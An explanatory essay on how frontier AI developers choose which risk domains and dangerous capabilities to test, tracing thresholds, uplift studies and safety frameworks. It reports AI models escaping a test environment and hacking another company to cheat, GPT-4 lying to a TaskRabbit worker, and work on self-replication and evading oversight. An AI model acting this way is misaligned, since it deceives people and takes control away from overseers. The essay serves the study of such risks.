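# Choosing which risk domains and capabilities to assess in frontier AI

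## What risk domains are and how a harm becomes a test

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before releasing one, a developer usually runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Nobody can test for harm in general, so the developer first picks a set of risk domains. A risk domain is a class of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, for which the developer runs separate tests and reaches a separate verdict.

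Many leading developers publish their choice in a safety framework, a policy that names the domains, sets thresholds for them and commits the company to respond when a model reaches one. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), every member covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattack; and advanced autonomous behaviour, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend or automates AI research. The Forum's earlier brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, listed only CBRN and cyberattack, and noted that there was no broad consensus on what else to include.

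In this field, a capability is something a model can do when properly prompted and equipped, whether or not it tends to do it. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still be able to help with them. Attackers can often get around refusals, so some developers test a version of the model with its refusals weakened.

### From a harm to a test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for turning a harm into a test, using cyberattack as the example. Evaluators start from the decision the test should inform, since a company deciding on a release and a regulator deciding on access rules may need different evidence. They then build a threat model, a step-by-step account of who could cause the harm, by what route, and where AI would help. They use it to work out which abilities matter, then set the level at which each becomes dangerous.

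The choice of attacker largely determines which abilities to test. Gekker and colleagues imagine a software developer who works at a critical infrastructure site and wants to attack it from inside. The test leaves out general programming skill, which this person already has, and scouting the target from outside, which an insider doesn't need to do. The insider lacks a way to move from one machine to the next without setting off ordinary security software, so the test should measure that ability.

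The same method applies in biology, where the harm might be a few people without scientific training acquiring a biological weapon. Analysts trace the steps leading to it, working either backwards from the catastrophe or forwards from what models can already do. The Frontier Model Forum advises combining the two approaches, using expert workshops, tabletop exercises and historical cases.

Evaluators call the steps along that route that stop most people bottlenecks. Some have little to do with knowledge. The group needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, which a chatbot cannot provide. Others require practical skill. Laboratory work often fails, and a trained biologist can usually guess why, but a novice does not know whether the problem is the sample, the instrument or the instructions. A model might plausibly remove this troubleshooting bottleneck, because an expert helping the novice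 would mostly be giving advice.

So the evaluators build a test of troubleshooting advice. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI took 108 questions about common published protocols, planted a serious error in each protocol, described the failed result and asked the model for the fix. Nineteen PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42%, and every model scored lower. On a separate set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions, also in the model card, every model beat the average human score of 40%. The same models scored below the human baseline on one troubleshooting test and above it on the other, so a single score is weak evidence of troubleshooting ability.

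The format of the questions also matters, because a novice puzzled by a culture dish would probably want to send the model a photograph of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes questions that pair a photograph with wording a beginner would use. Models first outperformed experts on these questions in mid-2025. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only 107 of the 279 questions in one virology benchmark, because the rest require images.

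The last step is the capability threshold, the level at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the companies' thresholds as variations on the idea that a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The field uses the term "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other tools available.

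Uplift therefore depends on which other tools a model is compared with, and in May 2025 the companies used different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available. If the baseline keeps moving, each new model may add little to the last one while the total help available keeps growing. A baseline fixed to one year avoids this problem, but over time it becomes less like the tools attackers actually have.

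No one says exactly what "significantly" means, either. Gekker and colleagues say a threshold should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be clear enough that experts who see the results will agree on whether the model has crossed it. The common biological threshold corresponds well to the threat but is rather unclear, so experts may disagree.

In practice, developers mostly use these tests to rule out danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's researchers map each threshold to a concrete score and would typically use a low score to argue that the model cannot enable the misuse and so needs no mitigations. A high score supports a weaker conclusion, because the novice still has to do the work.

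*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate put their success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial cannot rule out a doubling of success. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

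Results from desk-based tests are very different. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies, including one in which 57 novices, working only at a computer, were 4.16 times as accurate with a model as without. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. It also reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more succeeded more often, though more motivated participants might also have used it more. Overall, models up to 2025 clearly made the written work easier but helped less with the manual work. The laboratory trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

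Many developers do not publish the steps that connect a harm to a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 11% for risk modelling. The company had a threshold for CBRN uplift but had published no step-by-step account of how that uplift would lead to harm. Without such an account, an outsider cannot judge whether the company is testing the right ability.

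### How a model changes an actor's distance to harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a gate and a ladder to describe how any actor, not only a novice, could come to cause harm. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, equipment, staff and access. Almost every actor starts with part of the ladder. A state weapons programme has most of it, while a lone amateur has a few rungs. A model adds rungs in the form of information, code, planning or speed. The gate's height represents only how difficult the harm is to cause, not how bad it would be.

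On this account, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. The capability is significant when it enables more people to cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide.

The same model can thus be close to harmless for one actor and dangerous for another. Musheno's example is a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and got 16 working viruses from nearly 300 attempts. The work required expert staff, specially tuned models and extensive screening, so it is weak evidence of what amateurs could do and better evidence of what a technically capable insider at a good laboratory could do.

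Sometimes the actor is the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test found a way out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get material that helped them cheat on the test. They could complete most of those steps unaided because a cyberattack takes place entirely on computers.

A production process can fail for lack of a single ingredient, however many other steps the model helps with. The ladder analogy doesn't capture this because it treats the steps as additive. Musheno partly corrects for this by asking evaluators to record the remaining physical constraints and human interventions, along with the actor, the bottleneck and the change in speed or scale. He also asks them to record whether the same capability helps defenders, which a threat model written from the attacker's side could easily omit.

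### Harms, abilities and outcomes for society

People use "risk domain" for different kinds of things, and published lists put them side by side. Some are harms, such as biological weapons. Others are abilities, such as autonomy and long-range planning, which might contribute to many harms or none. Others are outcomes for society, such as power concentration, in which a small group gains control over a state or society and escapes the usual checks.

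The UK AI Security Institute's list, for example, covers cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy skills, safeguards, societal impacts and loss of control (people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model). Safeguards are a defence rather than a danger. Self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, appears under both autonomy skills and loss of control.

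Older fields make clearer distinctions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that standard risk management separates the source of a risk, the event it may lead to and the consequences. For example, a capability is a source, a successful attack on a hospital network is an event, and the resulting patient deaths are a consequence.

Lists that mix these levels are hard to compare, even by length. A developer that lists "cyber" and "autonomy" may run the same tests as one that lists only "attacks on infrastructure". A missing item can also mislead, because a framework that never mentions power concentration may still include tests of hacking and planning, both of which would help someone seize power. If a framework lists "autonomy", readers have to guess which harm the developer has in mind, since long-range planning is just as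 useful for running a warehouse.

Test results also mean different things depending on the kind of domain. If the domain is a harm, evaluators can follow the steps described above and end with a test of a bottleneck. If it is an ability, they start with a test and must then supply the threat models. There will probably be several, and a threshold that is strict enough for one harm may be too lax for another. Outcomes for society are harder still to test for, because they depend on laws, institutions and the conduct of many people. A model can write propaganda in any quantity, but as Musheno notes, political influence also requires an audience and a platform. Some of these outcomes are structural harms, which arise from many uses of AI together, so no test of a single user with a single model would reveal them. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that criteria based on capabilities are poorly suited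 to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights.

To compare two lists fairly, an evaluator therefore has to rewrite each entry as a route, with an actor, an ability and a harm. Outcomes for society may still be just as important, and evaluators may be able to break them down into testable abilities.

### Why developers have to choose

Tests differ widely in the time and resources they need. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, comparing a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days, and testing for a bottleneck takes from a few days to a couple of weeks when a model is near a threshold. The most direct evidence comes from having people attempt part of the real route to harm, with and without the model. The Forum calls this "extremely resource intensive" and suggests doing it periodically instead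 of for every model.

The trial by Hong and colleagues ran for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped biosafety laboratory and took up to about 24,000 hours of participants' time. Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. The sessions ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. Even with this much work, the trial tested only one kind of actor in one domain.

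Cyber tests have also become expensive, even though they need no laboratory. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request to build a test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

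The time available before release also limits testing. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of developers' published statements, lists three weeks for the testing organisation METR with GPT-5 in 2025, and three working days for the UK AI Security Institute with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another outside tester, did not formally assess Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks, its term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models.

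Adding another automated benchmark takes few resources, and a developer could probably screen for many more domains than it does now. The hard choices are about expert time, secure facilities and the weeks before a release, because a serious study of one domain leaves less of these for the others. Developers allocate these resources in different ways. OpenAI, for example, judges candidate domains against five criteria, but few developers publish how they weigh one domain against another.

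A domain left off the list usually gets no threshold, so the company has made no advance commitment to add safeguards or stop when models become capable in that domain. The domain may still get some attention, since many developers have broader policies for ordinary risks.

Risk domains that get more attention seem to have stronger safeguards, at least roughly. The UK AI Security Institute tried to get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer biological misuse requests. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's. They often found safeguards outside biological misuse much easier to defeat. This may be partly because biological misuse overlaps less with legitimate work, which makes it easier to block. Cyberattack is also on nearly every list of risk domains, so being listed does not guarantee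 strong safeguards.

Developers can also add tests after something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

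## How biology, cyberattack, autonomy and persuasion became the standard domains

Most of today's risk domains entered company policy in 2023. People had been listing the dangers of AI for years before that, but their lists were rather different.

### Before 2023: drones, hacking and fake news

In February 2017, about three dozen researchers met in Oxford for a workshop on "bad actor risks" in AI. Its chairs came from two university centres studying large-scale risks, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), divided the risks into threats to digital, physical and political security. Digital threats included automated hacking and personalised phishing emails. Physical threats included sabotaged driverless cars and drone attacks, some by swarms of thousands.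 Political threats included surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

Biological weapons do not appear in the report's summary, although one participant came from a biosecurity organisation. The omission probably reflects the technology of the time. Brundage and colleagues considered only systems that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. The impressive systems of 2017 recognised images and played games, and no chatbot could yet explain a laboratory protocol.

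The 2018 report also left out economic disruption and structural harm, such as mass unemployment, competition that erodes safety standards, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. It called these threats "real, important, and urgent" and excluded them only because the workshop had chosen deliberate attacks as its subject.

A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI had to apply this sort of thinking to a product. It announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company held back the others because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. Most of these risks fall under what later lists call persuasion. OpenAI chose to focus on these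 risks itself, because the model's one notable skill was writing.

OpenAI released the larger versions over nine months while outside partners studied them. Cornell University tested how easily machine-written disinformation fooled people, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at uses by extremists. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some talk of misuse, which they attributed to press coverage, but no sign that the people discussing it had the skills or plans to carry it out. They could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

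### GPT-4 and the first tests for autonomy

By March 2023 OpenAI's list was much longer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a "system card", a safety report on the model, which covers twelve risks, including invented facts, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons, economic impacts and "acceleration", the danger that a release speeds up the race between developers. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts, choosing their fields partly from risks already seen in language models and partly from areas where users were showing interest. OpenAI acknowledged that this approach probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms", and that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

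OpenAI examined some of the twelve risks much more thoroughly than others. Experts asked both GPT-4 and search engines questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research, though its longer answers were often vague or wrong. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. For acceleration, OpenAI asked forecasters how the way it released GPT-4 would affect the AI race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it. Economic impacts were on OpenAI's list in early 2023, but no one tested the model for them. OpenAI summarised existing research and said it would keep monitoring them.

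Autonomy joined the list for a different reason. OpenAI gave early access to its models to ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR. It asked the team to look for "power-seeking", which means gathering money, computers or influence because they help with almost any goal. No one had seen a language model do this on its own in the real world, and OpenAI called the risk speculative. Its concern came from theoretical work suggesting that, for most goals, the best plans include acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

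ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4, given a little money and a cloud computing account, could earn more money and set up copies of itself, and found that it could not. In one exercise, however, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. When the worker joked that it might be a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) explain the team's reasoning more fully in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. A system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" can make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and try another strategy when one fails. They did not require the system to be able to escape from its developer, since someone might steal or leak the model. They chose this capability largely because it makes every other danger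 harder to estimate. If a model can multiply outside human control, evaluators have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over several years. Copies might improve their own skills in weapons design, and even crude crimes such as blackmail could do great damage at that scale.

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, all meant to be easier than real replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One took more than a hundred actions to prepare a phishing email for a Harvard student, and personalised it with facts about someone else with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from the dangerous level, but that the tests could not rule out the next generation of models reaching it.

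### A shared list of dangerous capabilities

In May 2023, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes put the separate worries into a single table. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
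- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, such as a model's knowledge that someone is testing it
- self-proliferation, which is close to ARC Evals' replication.

They chose most of these capabilities because they would help someone gain influence or threaten security. Others, such as situational awareness, would help a model with the wrong goals evade human oversight. Biology appears as an example under weapons acquisition, and drones no longer appear. Tests already existed for a few of the nine. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a game, "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

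Shevlane and colleagues also explained that they left out structural harms because these depend heavily on factors outside the model, so testing the model "sheds less light" on them. Testability therefore affected the scope. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with their own definition of an extreme risk, which includes not only tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage but also "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse", which would itself be a structural harm.

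### Why Anthropic started with biology

Meanwhile, Anthropic was studying one domain, biology, in depth. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months in which biosecurity experts spent over 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of the company's model. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Anthropic concluded that, without safeguards, models might pose real biological risks within two to three years.

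Rocco Casagrande, who chaired the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, told the US Senate that Anthropic had originally approached his firm (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023). Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it. They asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models answered almost all of the questions correctly at least some of the time. Versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier did much worse, which Casagrande took as a sign that the remaining errors would not last.

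Anthropic gave partly practical reasons for choosing biology. It said that national security circles already had "a wealth of expertise" for building threat models and tests, and that governments' familiarity with the area made it easier for them to work with companies. Anthropic described biology as a test project for a method it hoped to apply elsewhere, including to deception, which it expected to become a danger later.

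The experts also influenced what counted as a biological risk. Anthropic had Gryphon ask more than 20 of them which kinds of misuse mattered most. Their answers went well beyond weapons and included collapsing an ecosystem, degrading the quality of life of an ethnic minority, and crippling the part of the economy that relies on biology. Casagrande wanted the field to avoid a "narrow lens". But the thresholds that companies later published deal mainly with making and using weapons.

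Casagrande acknowledged that no one had yet run an experiment large enough to measure uplift properly. In a small study by RAND, a research organisation, teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack better than teams with only the internet, but they did no better on the scientific side. Biology was therefore becoming a standard domain before anyone had reliably measured uplift.

### How the list settled

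Governments took up the same domains within months. In July 2023 several leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House. Anthropic quotes the text as including testing for "some of the most significant sources of AI risks, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity". Anthropic had both lobbied for the commitments and signed them, so it is hard to tell how far the government led or followed the companies.

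President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results. Its definition of such models gave three examples of danger: helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier models might amplify disinformation.

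Companies were writing their own policies at the same time. METR had proposed the idea of a safety framework, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It concentrated on catastrophic misuse, especially CBRN weapons, and on autonomy. A revised version, Anthropic (2024), sets thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and puts cyberattack on a watch list without a threshold. Anthropic treated cyberattack differently from CBRN weapons because the skills behind a cyberattack might also help defenders, whereas it saw no clear reason to expect better defences to offset the CBRN danger.

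In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Its four domains were cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI wanted a fairly short list, and said it had tried to find the "minimal set of 'tripwires'" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Scoring each domain separately would let one dangerous result trigger a response and allow specialists to design the tests.

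The four domains look like a condensed version of the nine capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues. OpenAI put deception under persuasion, combined replication with AI research under autonomy, and gave no heading to political strategy or situational awareness. Its policy covered catastrophic risk and left out economic impacts, which OpenAI had discussed in March. OpenAI kept persuasion because a model could make convincing material almost free to produce. The highest level on its persuasion scale was a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest.

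OpenAI said its list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but thought the most important dangers were likely to be ones no one had listed. He was inclined to add one or two categories for a model's general intelligence and economic value. He worried that people would be under pressure to hand decisions over to a very useful model, a risk that none of the four domains would cover.

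Google DeepMind used the shared list most directly. The report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), cites Shevlane and colleagues for the idea of dangerous capabilities, and Kinniment and colleagues for its tests of self-proliferation. The models had mixed success at persuading or deceiving human participants in conversation. Phuong and colleagues presented a larger set of these tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), covering persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and a model's reasoning about itself. Two months later, Google DeepMind's first safety framework listed autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, but not persuasion, although the company already had tests for it.

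In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The commitments did not prescribe risk domains, so each company could have drawn up its own list. Twelve of the twenty eventually published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower or less specific.

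### What twelve companies cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies. The counts below are based on METR's short summary of each policy. They hold only for December 2025 because companies revise their policies often.

| Domain | Policies, out of 12 | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, often with chemical, radiological and nuclear | 11 | All but Cohere |
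| Cyberattack | 11 | All but Naver; Cohere covers malware |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Autonomy, loss of control or misalignment | 5 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, Nvidia |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | Cohere |
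| Power concentration, economic disruption, conventional military uses | 0 | None |

Nearly all of the twelve policies cover biology and cyberattack. Eight address automated AI research or autonomy, but they divide the subject differently. Persuasion, one of OpenAI's original four domains, is now rare.

METR's March 2025 edition also listed two companies as covering persuasion, but they were OpenAI and Nvidia. OpenAI removed persuasion in a revision that spring, and Google DeepMind later added harmful manipulation. The policies of Nvidia, Cohere and Naver have no capability thresholds, so by December only Google DeepMind had committed to a threshold for manipulation.

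A developer can also be listed as covering a domain without having set a threshold for it. METR listed cyberattack for Anthropic in December but not in March. Anthropic had been monitoring the domain since October 2024 without setting a threshold, so the difference may reflect a change in how METR counts more than a change in Anthropic's policy.

### Why the lists converged

Twenty companies were free to choose which risk domains to assess, and those that published mostly chose the same ones. There are several possible explanations, which fit some domains better than others.

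Existing expertise in weapons and national security clearly helped biology become a standard domain. Anthropic said so at the time, and Casagrande's statement shows that an established profession supplied the questions. The cybersecurity profession was even larger. But expertise can't fully explain which domains became standard. Autonomy did, although governments had no established profession concerned with models that copy themselves. Specialists in drones and autonomous weapons attended the 2017 workshop and helped write its report, yet their subject dropped off the list. The most likely reason is that the frontier models of 2023 were chatbots, which were more useful to a novice biologist than to a drone operator, though no document from the period confirms this.

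The early AI safety community is a much better explanation for autonomy and automated AI research. ARC Evals designed the replication test and later, as METR, first proposed safety frameworks. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center co-wrote both the replication study and the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Five of that paper's authors had also worked on the 2018 report, including Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. This overlap shows that the same people were in contact, and it fits OpenAI's admission about whose risks were top of mind. But companies might have chosen the same domains without them, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had staff who already held these concerns.

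Companies also borrowed from one another. Anthropic says it based its priorities partly on conversations with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The wording of the policies is stronger evidence of borrowing. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, grades CBRN risk as low, medium, high or critical. Medium means helping existing experts with known threats, and high means helping experts with novel threats or less skilled people with known ones. OpenAI had used the same four grades, with very similar definitions, in December 2023. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, sets its biological threshold at a person with "only introductory biology experience", and OpenAI's example had been a student with one introductory biology course. Borrowing probably explains why the later lists look alike, but not the original choices, which came from a handful of people at three companies and a few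 research institutes.

The availability of tests seems to have mattered most in deciding which broad kinds of risk to exclude. Shevlane and colleagues said they excluded structural harms partly because model tests reveal less about them. Availability seems to have mattered less in choosing among the remaining domains. Google DeepMind left out persuasion even though it could test it, and nearly everyone included biology at a time when, according to Casagrande, the decisive experiment did not exist.

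These domains may simply be the most dangerous. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that it is "not necessarily intuitive" for every frontier developer's framework to mention biology, given how many other threats a general-purpose model might pose. It gives two reasons for the focus: a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the material obstacles that used to protect the public. These are good reasons to include biology, but they reveal little about how its risks compare with those of the candidates that companies left out, and the early frameworks did not include such a comparison.

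## The case for a short list limited to catastrophic harm

The frameworks of 2023 listed risk domains but gave no general rule for choosing them. The rule OpenAI published in April 2025, in its *Preparedness Framework*, is probably the clearest public case for a short list. The framework starts from the premise that only a few AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage that runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the bar this high so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and it relies on other policies for less severe harms.

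### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI pays closest attention to its Tracked Categories, testing them before each major release and preparing safeguards in advance. A domain becomes a Tracked Category only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the model's capability to severe harm. This rules out vague fears that a very capable model will destabilise the world. It also rules out dangers no one has thought of yet, which OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep looking for.

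A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track its potential for harm, so a risk with no good test fails this criterion however large it is.

One plausible threat model that reaches the bar is enough to meet the severity criterion. Discriminatory hiring tools, ordinary fraud and a chatbot that encourages one person's suicide all seem to fall below it. OpenAI does not specify whether many small harms can add up to a severe one. Two hundred million frauds of $1,000 each would cost $200 billion, though each victim's loss would be far below the bar.

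A harm is net new if the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A model that only repeats what a search engine could find in 2021 therefore does not create a net new harm.

The last criterion is that, once the harm happens, either people feel it immediately or it is inevitable because there is no feasible way to put it right. A slow harm can therefore still qualify if nobody can reverse it, but not if people could correct it as it builds up.

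OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed these criteria "in part", but does not specify which ones it borrowed.

A capability that fails one of OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category can still become a Research Category if it might contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Research Categories have no capability thresholds. Persuasion is neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category.

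### How biology passed and autonomy came apart

Biology meets all five criteria, some more easily than others. OpenAI divides the path to an attack into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and tests how much useful information a model provides at each stage, including help with failed laboratory work. That makes the risk plausible and at least roughly measurable. The risk is also severe, because OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths.

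States built biological weapons long before language models existed, so the harm is net new only because more people could now cause it. OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", reflects this, since a model reaches it if it can meaningfully help people with a basic technical background create a known threat.

An epidemic spreads over weeks or months, so biological harm has to qualify as irremediable rather than instantaneous. OpenAI argues that it does because society has few safeguards against a new agent. This argument is less convincing for known agents, several of which have vaccines or treatments. OpenAI puts chemical weapons in the same category, although it considers them potentially less severe and uses its biological tests as the indicator for both.

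Autonomy was harder to fit to the criteria. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a single domain called "model autonomy", and the 2025 version divides it into three parts:

- AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, is a Tracked Category.
- Long-range autonomy is a Research Category. It means carrying out a long series of actions that adds up to a severe threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
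- Autonomous replication and adaptation is also a Research Category.

OpenAI argues that self-improvement poses a distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, because AI capabilities might accelerate too quickly for anyone to track. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The higher threshold, Critical, is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI moved the other two parts down because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature".

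This division is open to question. OpenAI describes the consequences of self-improvement as hard to predict, so the path from that capability to thousands of deaths is hardly more specific than the path from replication, which outside researchers had been describing and testing since 2023. The better defence is that faster AI research would bring about every other danger sooner. Anthropic had already made a similar choice. According to the version history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 it stopped treating replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and added a threshold for AI research. It had chosen replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

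OpenAI also defined replication narrowly, leaving out any harm that depends on a capability it already tracks. If a model hacked its way onto new servers, OpenAI would count the danger as cyberattack. Replication could therefore become a serious problem without qualifying as its own domain.

The division affected safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyberattack was the only category that triggered these safeguards. A model could be very good at acting on its own without triggering any of them, as long as it stayed below the thresholds for the tracked domains. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did roughly what OpenAI had described under long-range autonomy, though on a far less than severe scale. A threshold for autonomy might not have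 prevented this, since cyberattack was already a tracked domain.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind include

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, is about catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses this term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". That bar sounds higher than OpenAI's, and it has no numbers. The policy has four thresholds:

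- A model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
- A model can stand in for the small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, with no way of reversing it.
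- AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

For the last of these, Anthropic currently tests only AI research. It gives three reasons: models are probably strongest there, the field is easier to assess, and rapid progress in AI could quickly bring on the other dangers.

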